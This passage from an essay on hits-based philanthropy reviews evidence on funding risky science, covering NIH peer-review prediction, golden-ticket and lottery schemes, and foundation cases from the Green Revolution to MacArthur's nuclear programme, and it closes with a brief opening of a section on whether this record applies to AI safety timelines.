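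Funders also disagree about how long to keep funding a struggling project. Ricón discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly dropping those that show little promise. Manso's theory recommends nearly the opposite, that funders commit to continued funding after early failure. Ricón objects that the 2015 model treats the supply of proposals as fixed, whereas scientists who expect a funder to drop them early may never propose slow projects.

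Which approach works better probably depends on how much early results reveal about a project. If a cheap six-month trial usually exposes a bad idea, a funder can end projects early without losing many good ones. But if good and bad projects look alike for four years, as the two groups in the HHMI study roughly did, early cuts will mostly remove projects at random.

Canada's health research agency at one time spent about a sixth of its budget on seven-year Foundation Grants. It closed the scheme because of inequities between men and women, research areas and institutions. Canada could have learned something from the scheme about whether such grants lead to better science, but Ricón found no analysis of this.

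### Results for the same money

Only the two NIH comparisons measured cost against output. The ERC's cost per breakthrough in the table is its early budget divided by the estimated number of breakthroughs.

| Programme | Comparison group | Main result | Result per unit of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer Award | Finalists, HHMI investigators, R01 grants | Experts rated Pioneers' papers close to HHMI's and above the rest | Fewer total citations than most R01 portfolios of equal cost |
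| NIH's own laboratories | NIH grants to outside institutions | The ranking depends on the measure | After adjustment, cheaper clinical citations but dearer papers and ordinary citations |
| ERC, panel grades | None | 20% breakthroughs, 58% major advances | Nearly €9 million per breakthrough, with nothing to compare it to |
| ERC, near-misses | Applicants just below the funding line | No significant overall gain in productivity | Not measured |
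| ERC, novelty | Unsuccessful applicants | Novel researchers less likely to win; no clear gain in risk-taking for established winners | Not measured |

Ordinary outside grants do better on papers and total citations in both NIH comparisons, so a donor who wants as much published research as possible has little reason to copy the Pioneer Award or set up an in-house laboratory. In-house research keeps its advantage in clinical citations when compared per dollar. This is encouraging for a donor with a practical goal, but the advantage may come from the laboratory's mission or its hiring, neither of which requires a high tolerance of risk.

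The Pioneers might also have an advantage in ratings after accounting for cost. If we took one paper from each of 100 Pioneers, about 75 would score above the level that a quarter of the matched R01 holders' papers reached. For the same money, NIH could have made about 200 R01 grants, and one paper from each of those scientists would give about 50 above that level. By this rough calculation, the Pioneer Award produced 50% more highly rated papers per dollar.

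That advantage disappears if the Pioneers were simply better scientists. Suppose half of their papers would have passed the same level on an ordinary R01. NIH could then have given R01s to all 100 Pioneers and to 100 others, and expected 50 good papers from the first group and 25 from the second, the same total of 75 that the Pioneer awards produced. The award's terms are better value only if the true share is below half. The finalists' citations looked much like the matched group's, apart from one exceptional paper, which suggests a lower share, but the reviewers had judged the finalists weaker candidates for this award.

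## Whether funders can pick winners in advance

Hits-based giving depends on funders choosing long shots better than chance. NIH is a good place to test for that skill, because its committees score applications before any money is spent and scientists must name their grants in the resulting papers. The percentile score ranks an application against the others its committee has reviewed, so a score of 5 puts it in the best 5 percent.

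### What review scores predict

In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), Lauer and colleagues compared the peer-review scores of 6,873 heart-research grants with the number of papers each grant produced that reached the top 10 percent by citations for their topic and year. A randomly chosen grant that produced such a paper would have a better score than one that didn't 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin toss. Grants with better scores produced slightly more top papers, but they also had bigger budgets, and scores weren't linked to the number of top papers per million dollars. However, the average grant produced about two of these papers, so the result is weak evidence about whether reviewers can predict rare breakthroughs.

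In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy, then at Open Philanthropy, gives more weight to Li and Agha's study of over 100,000 NIH grants. It found that better scores went with more papers, citations and patents, even among applicants with similar records. A proposal with a top score was about twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to lead to a paper in the top 0.1 percent by citations. Clancy thought a really accurate system might have made it something like ten times as likely.

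Many grants in Li and Agha's data had scores too weak to be funded today. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, therefore reanalysed only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better. Among these, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations, and their discrimination between grants above and below the median was 0.54. Grants with scores of 2 or better earned more citations than the rest, but scores from 3 to 20 had almost no predictive value. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations. Clancy suspected that the disagreement came from the use of raw citation counts, which a few enormous successes can dominate, but agreed that the scores don't look very informative in either analysis.

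For a hits-based funder, the two results are closer than they seem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 grants have a 2 percent chance of a great success and the other 900 have a 1 percent chance. A score that perfectly identified the better 100 would have a discrimination of only 0.54, because most successes would still come from the larger group. But a funder that backed only those 100 would nearly double its success rate. A funder with a discrimination close to 0.5 can therefore still be usefully good at picking the very best proposals, though it can't reliably predict which individual grants will succeed.

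### Why funded grants are a poor test

All of these studies cover only applications that won funding. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrated why this is a problem using a test once used to select trainee pilots. Across all applicants, its scores had a 0.64 correlation with completing the training. Among the 13 percent with the best scores, the correlation was 0.18. The test was no worse for this group, but the correlation fell because the data no longer included the people it would have screened out.

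NIH's data have the same gap. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of the reviews, found that 97 percent of new R01 awards in 2007 and 2008 went to applications in the top 30 percentiles. The exceptions weren't typical of applications with similar scores, because NIH staff had picked them and often negotiated changes to the project. If staff choose the best ten of 100 low-scoring applications, those ten may do as well as the high scorers, and the scores will then look useless even if they were right about the other 90.

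Bias can also make grant scores look more predictive than they are, because better-scoring grants tend to get more money, which helps them produce more papers.

A fairer test came in 2009, when a US economic stimulus law gave NIH extra money. NIH spent about $1.7 billion of it on applications that reviewers had judged worthwhile but had missed the usual funding cutoff. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) found that these projects had 13.8 percent less citation impact per dollar than projects funded in the normal way. According to Clancy's account of the results, a normal project had a 7 percent chance of producing one of the most cited 5 percent of papers, compared with 4 percent for a stimulus project.

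The difference almost disappeared once Park and colleagues accounted for team size, recent grant income and the institution's history of winning grants. Reviewers may therefore have been responding to facts that anyone could find on an application form. Li and Agha's scores still predicted results after similar adjustments, so the two studies differ on how much the reviewers' own judgement added.

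Stimulus grants from NIH's heart institute did relatively better. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 of them with 458 ordinary grants and found similar citation impact per million dollars, with medians of 2.15 and 2.03. But the typical stimulus grant was just over half as large and lasted three years instead of nearly five. If a laboratory's first dollars produce more than its later ones, small grants will score well on this measure even when their projects are slightly worse.

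Funding projects just below the usual cutoff therefore seems to produce slightly weaker results. Neither comparison covers the applications that reviewers thought were poor, where their judgement may be most useful.

### How much depends on who reviews

In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) examined 2,705 proposals to Australia's main health research funder, which had paid for 620 of them. Panels of 7 to 13 people had scored each proposal. The researchers repeatedly drew new sets of scores at random from each panel's real ones, so that one member's score might count twice and another's not at all, and checked which proposals still scored high enough to be funded.

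Of the 620 winners, 59 percent sometimes lost when the scores were redrawn. Only 9 percent of all proposals won every time, and 61 percent lost every time. The 59 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because a proposal that lost in a single draw counted the same as one that lost in half of them. But the redrawn scores came from people who had heard the same discussion, and Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to disagree more.

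Agreement among reviewers shows consistency but not accuracy, because they could agree on everything and still be wrong. But if a decision changes with the choice of reviewers, it can't depend much on the proposal. Panels were fairly consistent about which proposals to reject, but much less consistent about which of the rest to fund.

Larger panels were more reliable. Expanding panels to 11 members cost about A$18,500, or 3 percent of the average grant, for each additional decision the researchers counted as reliable. A private funder saves time by leaving the decision to one or two people, but the fees of ten more reviewers would be trivial compared with a grant of $160 million.

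### What happens to risky work

Even reviewers who can recognise good work may be reluctant to back work that could fail. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for this reluctance in 103,164 cycles of NIH R01 funding between 1980 and 2015, about 45 percent of which led to a renewal. Risk cannot be observed directly, so they inferred it from each grant's papers in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

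| Measure of risk | How it works | Shortfall in the renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The gap in citation percentile between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the grant's most disruptive paper while ignoring the work it built on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | The share of subject-keyword pairs that the scientist hadn't used in the previous five years | 6.9 points |
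| Standing out | The share of keyword pairs found in no other funded proposal from the same NIH institute and committee that year | 4.0 points |

These estimates adjust for the scientist's age, record and institution, among other things. Azoulay and Greenblatt stress that they are correlations. Each measure also has a weakness. A grant with papers at the 95th and 10th percentiles counts as riskier than one with papers at the 95th and 80th, but a committee could prefer the second because it contained no weak paper. Most of the disruption gap comes from unusually high renewal rates for the least disruptive grants, and the most disruptive grants were renewed more often than those just below them. Pivoting may reflect either boldness or a move into work the scientist lacks the expertise to do.

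The four measures use different information, though, and their results all go in the same direction. The true penalty could also be larger, because the data exclude both risky proposals that never won a first grant and projects that failed so completely that they produced no papers.

It is harder to say whether the penalty is too large. Committees rewarded novelty, measured by keyword pairs that were new to the whole medical literature, so they weren't hostile to new topics as such. On most measures, they penalised risk more heavily in newer investigators, about whom they knew least. Among renewed grants, riskier ones generally went on to earn more patent citations, which suggests that NIH held them to a higher standard. But that comparison uses the average renewed grant, and the best evidence would come from risky grants that narrowly missed renewal.

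Park and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the stimulus money. Projects chosen in the normal way produced more top papers and more variable results than the stimulus projects, which doesn't fit the view that the NIH avoids risk. Committees may accept risk in a promising proposal and then penalize its visible results when the scientist applies for renewal. If so, a funder that wants bold work has to consider how it treats renewals as well as whom it picks.

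### Trusting one enthusiast

One proposed remedy is to let a single reviewer overrule the panel. The theory is that averaging reviewers' opinions rejects proposals that one reviewer loves and the others don't. Since 2017 Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has let each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme guarantee funding for one proposal. In its 2027 budget request, the US National Science Foundation proposed trials of the same idea, known as a golden ticket.

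*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reported that the published study of Villum's programme can't show whether the decisive votes found better research, because it uses interviews and surveys about how grantees saw risk. Wang instead tested the theory on data from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes the scores of papers it rejects. The data contain 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024.

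Wang imagined giving the conference extra places each year, equal to 10 percent of the papers it accepted, and filling them with rejected papers chosen by several rules. Wang measured the outcome by each paper's citation percentile after two years among that year's submissions. The table compares each rule with a lottery.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Difference from a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
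|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule used the gap between the top two scores, adjusted for the average. It did 7.75 points worse than ranking by average score and about as well as the lottery, within a five-point margin that Wang set after seeing preliminary results. With half as many extra places, the data were too noisy to establish equivalence with the lottery.

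Wang matched 698 pairs of rejected papers with equal average scores, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance. For example, one paper might have scores of 8, 5 and 5 and the other three 6s. The difference in later citations was 0.17 points, which is practically nothing, even though the reviewer who gave the 8 might feel strongly that the panel had missed something.

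Selecting papers by their highest single score worked well because papers with one very high score tend to have good averages too. The advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. One person's enthusiasm is therefore informative when nobody else has assessed a project, but it adds little once several others have assessed it and disagreed.

That is awkward for Karnofsky's ideal of finding a trusted specialist who is excited about an unusual approach. Such a specialist may still know things that a score doesn't capture. A reviewer with only one ticket would presumably use it more carefully than someone filling in a form, and a grantmaker may spend weeks on one proposal. But a funder that relies on such specialists should collect independent opinions first and record when it overrules them, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the specialists choose better than the average of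 those opinions.

Papers are also an imperfect stand-in for grants. Conference reviewers judge finished work, while a funder judges a plan and the people who will carry it out. Authors can revise a rejected paper and publish it elsewhere, but a rejected project may never happen. Wang could find citation records for only 70 percent of the rejected papers, and the rest might include some that a lone supporter was right about.

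The choice of outcome matters even more for hits-based giving. Suppose a rule picks the same 100 papers as a lottery, except that it replaces one middling paper with the most cited paper of the year. The average percentile rises by only half a point, too little for this study to detect. As Wang put it, "A null on the mean is not a null on the tail." The results suggest that lone enthusiasts don't generally spot better work, but they can't rule out that these enthusiasts occasionally find something extraordinary.

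Many scientists would like disagreement to count in a proposal's favour. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects. The researchers preferred projects that divided reviewers, and experts in the proposal's own field had the strongest preference. The study did not test whether such projects produce better results. According to Wang, an earlier study of 227 funded applications, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, found no link between disagreement and citations, but it had the usual limitation of excluding rejected applications. The divisive proposals that ARPA-E's programme directors chose apparently did not harm the agency's short-term results.

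### Letting chance decide

If reviewers can't rank the good proposals, a funder could ask them only to identify which proposals are good. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH reviewers identify the best 20 percent of applications and choose among them at random or by the agency's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already does something similar with its Explorer Grants. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* describes the process. Applicants submit six pages without their names, and three panel members judge whether the idea is viable and could transform its field. A ballot then decides among the proposals that pass. According to Wang, applicants to the scheme favoured random selection by about two to one.

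This shows that a partial lottery is workable and that applicants will mostly accept it, but not whether the winners do better research than a panel's favourites would have done. The clearest gain is lower cost. Applicants to the Australian funder spent a median of 22 working days on each proposal, and their time made up 85 percent of the competition's A$48 million cost. A short application form and a draw could save much of that, provided applicants didn't submit many more proposals as a result.

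A lottery can also discard useful information. In the earlier example of 1,000 grants, a draw among all 1,000 would yield 1.1 great successes per 100, while picking the best 100 would yield two. Graves and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the panel funds the clear winners, rejects the clear losers and draws lots for the proposals it can't separate. That fits the evidence better than a draw among all the good applications, because review scores seem to be most informative at the very top. A funder that kept records of such a draw would also learn how much difference its money had made.

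### How much skill to assume

Clancy reads the evidence as showing that reviewers can at best find projects with about twice the average chance of being a hit. A donor can reasonably use that figure as an upper limit when a funder offers no record of its own. The average covers only projects that had already won funding, so the figure leaves out whatever reviewers achieve by rejecting bad ideas, which could be considerable.

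Doubling the odds of a big success helps, but often not enough to settle the choice between a long shot and a safe option. In the earlier example of 100 grants, a method that averaged one big success per 300 grants produced about $104 million of value. Doubling its success rate would raise that to $204 million, barely more than the $200 million from the safe portfolio. A tenfold improvement would produce about $1 billion, but nothing in the record of scientific review supports assuming that much skill. Even at the doubled rate, 149 grants would fail for every success, and a funder would need about 450 grants for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

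## How foundations' long-term bets turned out

Most of the grants in those studies could never have produced a success on the scale Karnofsky had in mind. Supporters of hits-based giving look to foundations and wealthy individuals for evidence that such successes happen. Two of their favourite examples are the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research in Mexico and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. Both donors backed work that changed the world, but it's harder to say how much of that change would have happened without them.

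### Crop research in Mexico

In 1941 the Rockefeller Foundation sent three agriculture professors on a 5,000-mile drive around Mexico to see how it could help the country grow more food. The foundation signed an agreement with the Mexican government two years later and ran a research programme there until 1965. The initial survey cost $20,000 and the first laboratory cost $192,800, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Green Revolution*. Norman Borlaug, one of the scientists the foundation hired, spent years breeding wheat that could resist a fungal disease called stem rust. Wheat production rose sharply once he crossed his plants with a short-stemmed variety that yielded more grain.

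The Ford and Rockefeller foundations and several governments' aid agencies then paid for international centres that bred high-yielding rice, wheat and maize. The spread of these crops through much of Asia and Latin America became known as the Green Revolution.

In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) estimated the Green Revolution's effects in 90 developing countries. Because improved seeds became available in different years for different crops, they could compare yields of crops that had new varieties with yields of crops that didn't yet. They then used what each country had grown beforehand to work out how much it stood to gain. The new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have left income per person in these countries 17 percent lower in 2010 and cost them about $83 trillion in total by then.

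The health effects were also large. In *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues used records of more than 600,000 children in 37 countries and found that the new crops cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a starting level of 18 percent. According to UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*, that meant three to six million infant deaths averted each year by 2000. Coefficient Giving repeats the popular figure of roughly one billion people saved from starvation, which is several times what the infant study supports, although the study leaves out older children and adults.

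Without the Rockefeller Foundation, the Green Revolution would probably still have happened, but later. Gollin and colleagues called a world without the Green Revolution a "somewhat implausible counterfactual". Mexico's president wanted to modernise farming, and the US government wanted Mexico as a wartime ally. During the Cold War, rich countries paid for crop research partly because they feared rural revolutions. Soto Laveaga points out in *CIMMYT's Early Years* that the foundation's Mexican programme also built on existing research stations. Borlaug told the US Senate in 1979 that the programme had begun at least seven years before any other foreign programme of technical help for farming. He was not a neutral witness, and the programme's head start doesn't show that the seeds arrived seven years sooner than they otherwise would have.

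If the loss grows in proportion to the delay, a one-month speed-up would have been worth about $700 billion. A donor responsible for one percent of that gain would have produced $7 billion in extra income.

The programme was also less of a gamble than its reputation suggests. Its scientists improved corn harvests early on simply by giving farmers the best existing Mexican varieties. By 1948, five years after the agreement, Mexico was growing all the corn it needed, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation’s Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965*. It reached the same point with wheat in 1956. The worldwide effect took decades, but long before then the trustees had good evidence that the work was succeeding.

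### Katharine McCormick and the pill

McCormick was one of the first women to graduate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and inherited a fortune when her husband died in 1947. In 1953 the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger introduced her to Gregory Pincus, a biologist who had lost his position at Harvard and was running a small laboratory. McCormick wrote a cheque that day. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning Birth Control* gives the amount as $40,000, and HistoryNet as $20,000. She went on to pay $150,000 to $180,000 a year and more than $2 million in all (about $20 million in today's money).

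Philanthropy Roundtable calls McCormick the sole funder of the work on the pill, but Pincus and his colleague Min Chueh Chang had been testing hormones on rabbits since 1951, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Gregory Goodwin Pincus (1903-1967)*. Sanger's family-planning organisation was paying for a small study, which McCormick's money turned into a full development programme. GBH's *How the Pill Was Born in Massachusetts* (2016) recounts that the researchers tested the pill on women in Massachusetts and then in places such as Puerto Rico, Haiti and Mexico. US regulators approved it as a contraceptive in 1960.

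Somebody would probably have developed a hormonal contraceptive eventually, since the idea and the first experiments came before McCormick's funding. But nobody else was about to pay for the work, and few other donors would have put $2 million into a disgraced biologist's research on a subject that most of the medical establishment avoided. In that respect, the case for her impact is stronger than the Rockefeller Foundation's. If she brought the pill forward by two years, and a million women used it in each of those years, she paid about $10 in today's money for each extra year that one woman used it.

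McCormick had another advantage over many donors who back long shots, because she knew exactly what she wanted and the researchers could soon test whether a hormone stopped ovulation.

### Forty-four grants for global health

The Gates Foundation set out to produce successes like these. Its Grand Challenges in Global Health programme invited scientists to propose their own ways to meet 14 goals the foundation had set, such as developing vaccines that didn't need refrigeration. Scientists submitted about 1,600 proposals, according to the Deccan Herald, and the foundation awarded around $450 million, more than double what Bill Gates had planned. Most of the money went to established scientists in grants of up to $20 million.

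After five years Gates gave the programme an "A" for drawing attention to the problems. But he had expected some projects to be saving lives by then, and now thought it would take about ten more years, according to KFF Health News' *New York Times Reports On Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges In Global Health*.

By the tenth anniversary, in 2014, spending on the original programme and its successors had reached $1 billion. HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates’ ‘Grand Challenges’* reported that none of the projects had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives. The foundation estimated that 20 percent of the original projects were on track to have a real-world impact, and Gates said he had expected about that many. Harold Varmus, a Nobel laureate who had chaired the programme's scientific board, said "We don't know" whether it had been a success, and wanted a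 critical evaluation.

The 20 percent estimate is unusually useful because it covers all the original grants, including the forgotten ones. It implies that about nine of the 44 projects would have an impact, at a cost of roughly $50 million for each of the nine. But it was the funder's own forecast, and a project could count as having an impact whether it helped a thousand people or a hundred million.

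Some projects produced good science that nobody could use. Researchers found promising ways to make vaccines that didn't need refrigeration, but Africa's vaccine-distribution system is built around refrigerators, so the foundation largely dropped the work. David McCoy, a public health expert, argued that the programme did harm mainly by using effort that could have helped people get existing treatments.

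The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (2015) covers only 14 of the 44 projects, so readers can't use it to check the 20 percent figure. One of the 14, which may turn out to be the programme's biggest success, shows why ten years may be too soon for a verdict. Scott O'Neill had been studying the bacterium Wolbachia for 25 years. He first hoped to fight dengue by using it to shorten mosquitoes' lives, then learned that it stops the virus from multiplying inside them. Field trials had only just started when the retrospective came out. In 2021 a randomised trial in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta found 77 percent fewer dengue cases where researchers had released mosquitoes carrying the bacterium.

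The foundation changed its methods sooner than that. In 2008 it began making $100,000 grants to test ideas, with more money for those that worked. Devex's *Gates Foundation Changes Strategy for Global Health Research* reported that the large commitments had made it hard to change course quickly, which is a drawback of the long, patient funding that Manso's theory recommends. But none of the small grants had produced the hoped-for results by 2014 either, so the programme doesn't show which approach is better.

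The US government's aid agency designed its own version of Grand Challenges to have an impact quickly. By 2014 the agency estimated that a cheap antiseptic gel for newborns' umbilical cords had already saved 5,000 lives in Nepal.

### Carnegie and the Soviet arsenal

Some foundations have tried to prevent catastrophes, which makes their results much harder to see. The best-known success of this kind is the 1991 Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons.

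The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, began funding research and meetings on nuclear risk in 1983. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation, another major funder, gave the Brookings Institution think tank $5 million over five years. In 1991 a Harvard team led by Ashton Carter used Carnegie's support to write *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how the Soviet Union could lose control of its nuclear weapons as it broke up.

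That November, Nunn and Congressman Les Aspin had to withdraw a plan to help the Soviet Union with money from the defence budget, largely because other politicians saw it as foreign aid. Six days later, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to brief Nunn and Lugar, and two days later Carter briefed a larger group of senators. The Senate then voted 86 to 8 to spend $500 million on securing and destroying the weapons. By the end of 2009, according to Lugar, the programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines.

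The historian Benjamin Soskis studied the foundations' part in this for Open Philanthropy. Soskis (2013) explains in *Nunn-Lugar Report* that some accounts treat the withdrawn plan as a scientific control, because Congress rejected it before the briefing and passed a similar one afterwards. It is a poor control because several other things changed in the same few weeks: Lugar, a Republican, had joined Nunn, a Democrat; Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help; and the new bill was easier to present as defence than as charity.

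The foundations' influence was real but is easy to exaggerate. The Commonwealth Club credits a Harvard and Stanford team, funded mainly by Carnegie, with conceiving the approach. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) more modestly describes its grants as laying the groundwork. Nunn had worried about the weapons for months, and his and Lugar's aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly. A delay could have mattered a great deal, since the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

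Most of this evidence comes from participants or from the foundations themselves. Soskis also didn't establish how much Carnegie and MacArthur had spent on the field over the previous decade, so nobody can calculate what the success cost.

### MacArthur's nuclear bet

MacArthur's later Nuclear Challenges programme was more ambitious. It aimed to end production of the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons and to eliminate existing stockpiles. The programme was one of the foundation's "Big Bets", large programmes with a time limit. Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur used it to make 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations.

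MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to follow the programme while it was running. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) compared the programme's progress with the sequence of results MacArthur had expected.

| Expected result | What the evaluators found by mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| In the short term, good policy ideas, better-informed officials and open channels between governments | Substantial progress |
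| By 2025, a stable system of nuclear treaties and norms | The system was considerably weaker than when the programme began |
| By 2030, a global agreement to end production and eliminate stockpiles | No clear path to an agreement |

The programme's grantees influenced some decisions, contributing to the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and to US funding for research on whether naval submarines could use uranium unsuitable for weapons. But the evaluators couldn't see how such national successes would lead to a global agreement. They also found little sign that grantees could sway the leaders of the US government, which had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran and from a missile treaty with Russia.

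MacArthur had anticipated part of this. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, it put more money into protecting existing agreements but kept the same methods and ultimate goals. The evaluators said the plan itself might have gaps, particularly in its explanation of how more research and better-informed officials would produce a stable system of treaties.

The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to leave the nuclear field. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, it explained that it saw no "line of sight" to its goals within the time it had set. It then spent about $30 million on 52 final grants meant to strengthen the field before MacArthur's funding ended.

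That explains why MacArthur ended the Big Bet better than why it stopped funding nuclear work altogether. The evaluators had assessed one strategy with fixed deadlines, and the foundation called their report one of several inputs to the decision. A new president had also taken over, and the officer who led the nuclear programme had left. A foundation with different priorities could have concluded from the same report that the field needed more modest goals and steady support.

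The exit hurt the field because MacArthur had been its largest funder since 2016. In *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*, grantees told Inside Philanthropy that nuclear security faced the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) describes a later effort by other funders to rebuild expertise, with a budget about a tenth of what the Big Bet spent.

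MacArthur had supported both the work behind Nunn–Lugar and the programme that disappointed. In both cases, foundations paid for research, built relationships and brought experts together with officials. The biggest difference was the political opportunity. In 1991 two powerful senators were already looking for a plan, while in 2020 the president distrusted the treaties that the grantees wanted to protect. An evaluator who had visited Carnegie's grantees in 1988, five years into that programme, might also have found good research, useful meetings and no clear path to the goal.

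This seems to favour patience, but any funder can claim that its opportunity hasn't come yet. A funder that wants to use this defence should say beforehand what opportunity it is preparing for and how long it is willing to wait.

### Judging success when nothing happens

Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that can't be credited to the MacArthur programme. If its grants cut the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 1.1 to 1 percent for five years, the chance of no attack in that period would rise from 94.6 to 95.1 percent. The most likely result would be no attack either way, so no evaluator could tell from the outcome whether the grants had done anything. Yet if an attack would kill a million people, the grants would have saved nearly 5,000 lives in expectation, at about $21,000 each.

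Evaluators therefore look at intermediate results. The Nunn–Lugar programme could count destroyed weapons, which is fairly strong evidence because a destroyed warhead can't be stolen or fired. Gienapp and colleagues had no such count for most of the MacArthur grants, so they combined interviews, surveys of grantees, studies of how members of Congress talked and voted, and data on nuclear materials. They sorted progress by whether it had slowed a decline, kept conditions stable or improved them, and found that most of it had only slowed a decline.

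That is a sensible way to treat prevention, since a programme can do good even while the world gets worse. But it requires guessing how much worse things would have become without the programme. The evaluators acknowledged that MacArthur's contribution was hard to isolate. Neither the number of nuclear-armed countries nor the number of weapons had risen during the programme, but the evaluators could find no clear link to the grants. Many of the people they interviewed received money from MacArthur or hoped to.

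N Square, a group that promotes new ways of working in the nuclear field, set itself an easier test in its *After Eight*. It claimed no direct effect on the spread of nuclear weapons and instead reported on the field's ability to innovate. A field can become more inventive and better connected without making an attack less likely, so a donor can learn little about safety from this kind of evidence.

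### A list of successes has no denominator

Donors usually read these stories in collections of successes, which are especially prone to survivorship bias. The best-known collection is a casebook of 100 foundation programmes by Joel Fleishman of Duke University and two research assistants. The programmes began between 1901 and 2002, and all 100 were successful or promising, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The accompanying book discussed some failures, but in less detail.

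In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed the whole casebook and was impressed by some of the achievements, especially in medical research. He also thought the casebook was too quick to credit foundations. In one case it implied that the Rockefeller Foundation's research on population had slowed population growth, which has many likelier causes. He mainly complained that it didn't report how many failures each foundation had alongside its successes. He blamed this more on foundations than on the casebook's authors, because foundations publish so little about whether their work succeeds.

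Nine of the 14 cases that Karnofsky found most impressive dated from before 1950, although 78 of the 100 cases were more recent. He put about two in five of the older cases in his top group, but about one in 16 of the newer ones. One possible reason is that governments now pay for much of what foundations once did. US public spending on health rose from 0.26 percent of national income in 1902 to about 7 percent in 2009. If that is right, a similar gift today could achieve less than the early successes suggest. But the older programmes have also had more time to show results, and a modest project from 1910 is less likely to appear in a casebook than a modest one from 1995.

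Open Philanthropy later commissioned more history, including Soskis's study. Open Philanthropy also examined how young fields grow, with cases ranging from environmentalism and the conservative legal movement to cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. The cases were not all successes, since cryonics has stayed tiny. But researchers chose them for what they might teach, not at random from all the fields that someone had tried to build.

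The success rate and the cost per success depend heavily on how many attempts foundations made, which the casebook doesn't report. Suppose Karnofsky's 14 cases were the only great successes of the past century, and each attempt cost about what McCormick spent, $20 million in today's money. If foundations made 1,000 such attempts, one in 71 succeeded, at a cost of $1.4 billion per success. If they made 100,000, one in 7,100 succeeded, at a cost of $143 billion per success.

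No study has supplied that denominator for foundations in general, and the count Hurford proposed never got past the planning stage. The Gates Foundation's 20 percent figure and the MacArthur evaluation by Gienapp and colleagues come closest, because both started from nearly all the grants in a programme. But the Gates figure was a forecast, and Gienapp and colleagues judged the strategy as a whole without reporting how many of the 228 grants succeeded. Each also covers only one programme, which a funder chose to examine.

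A success as large as the Green Revolution could justify even the more expensive of those two rates, $143 billion per success. Delaying it by ten years would have cost $83 trillion, so a delay of one week would have cost about $160 billion. But hardly any of the other cases come close to that size. If the Green Revolution is the only foundation success of its kind since 1900, the record is compatible with an average anywhere from five or six per century to one every few thousand years.

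## Whether the science record applies to AI safety

Farmers would have lost a great deal if better wheat had reached them ten years late, but they could still have used it. An alignment method that arrives after companies have lost control of their systems may be worthless. AI safety also differs from biology and farming in that a grant can do serious harm, researchers have no agreed measure of success, and AI companies may pay for much of the work anyway.

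### How much time is left

HHMI's scientists took four to five years to pull ahead of similar scientists, and some forecasters think alignment researchers have much less time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

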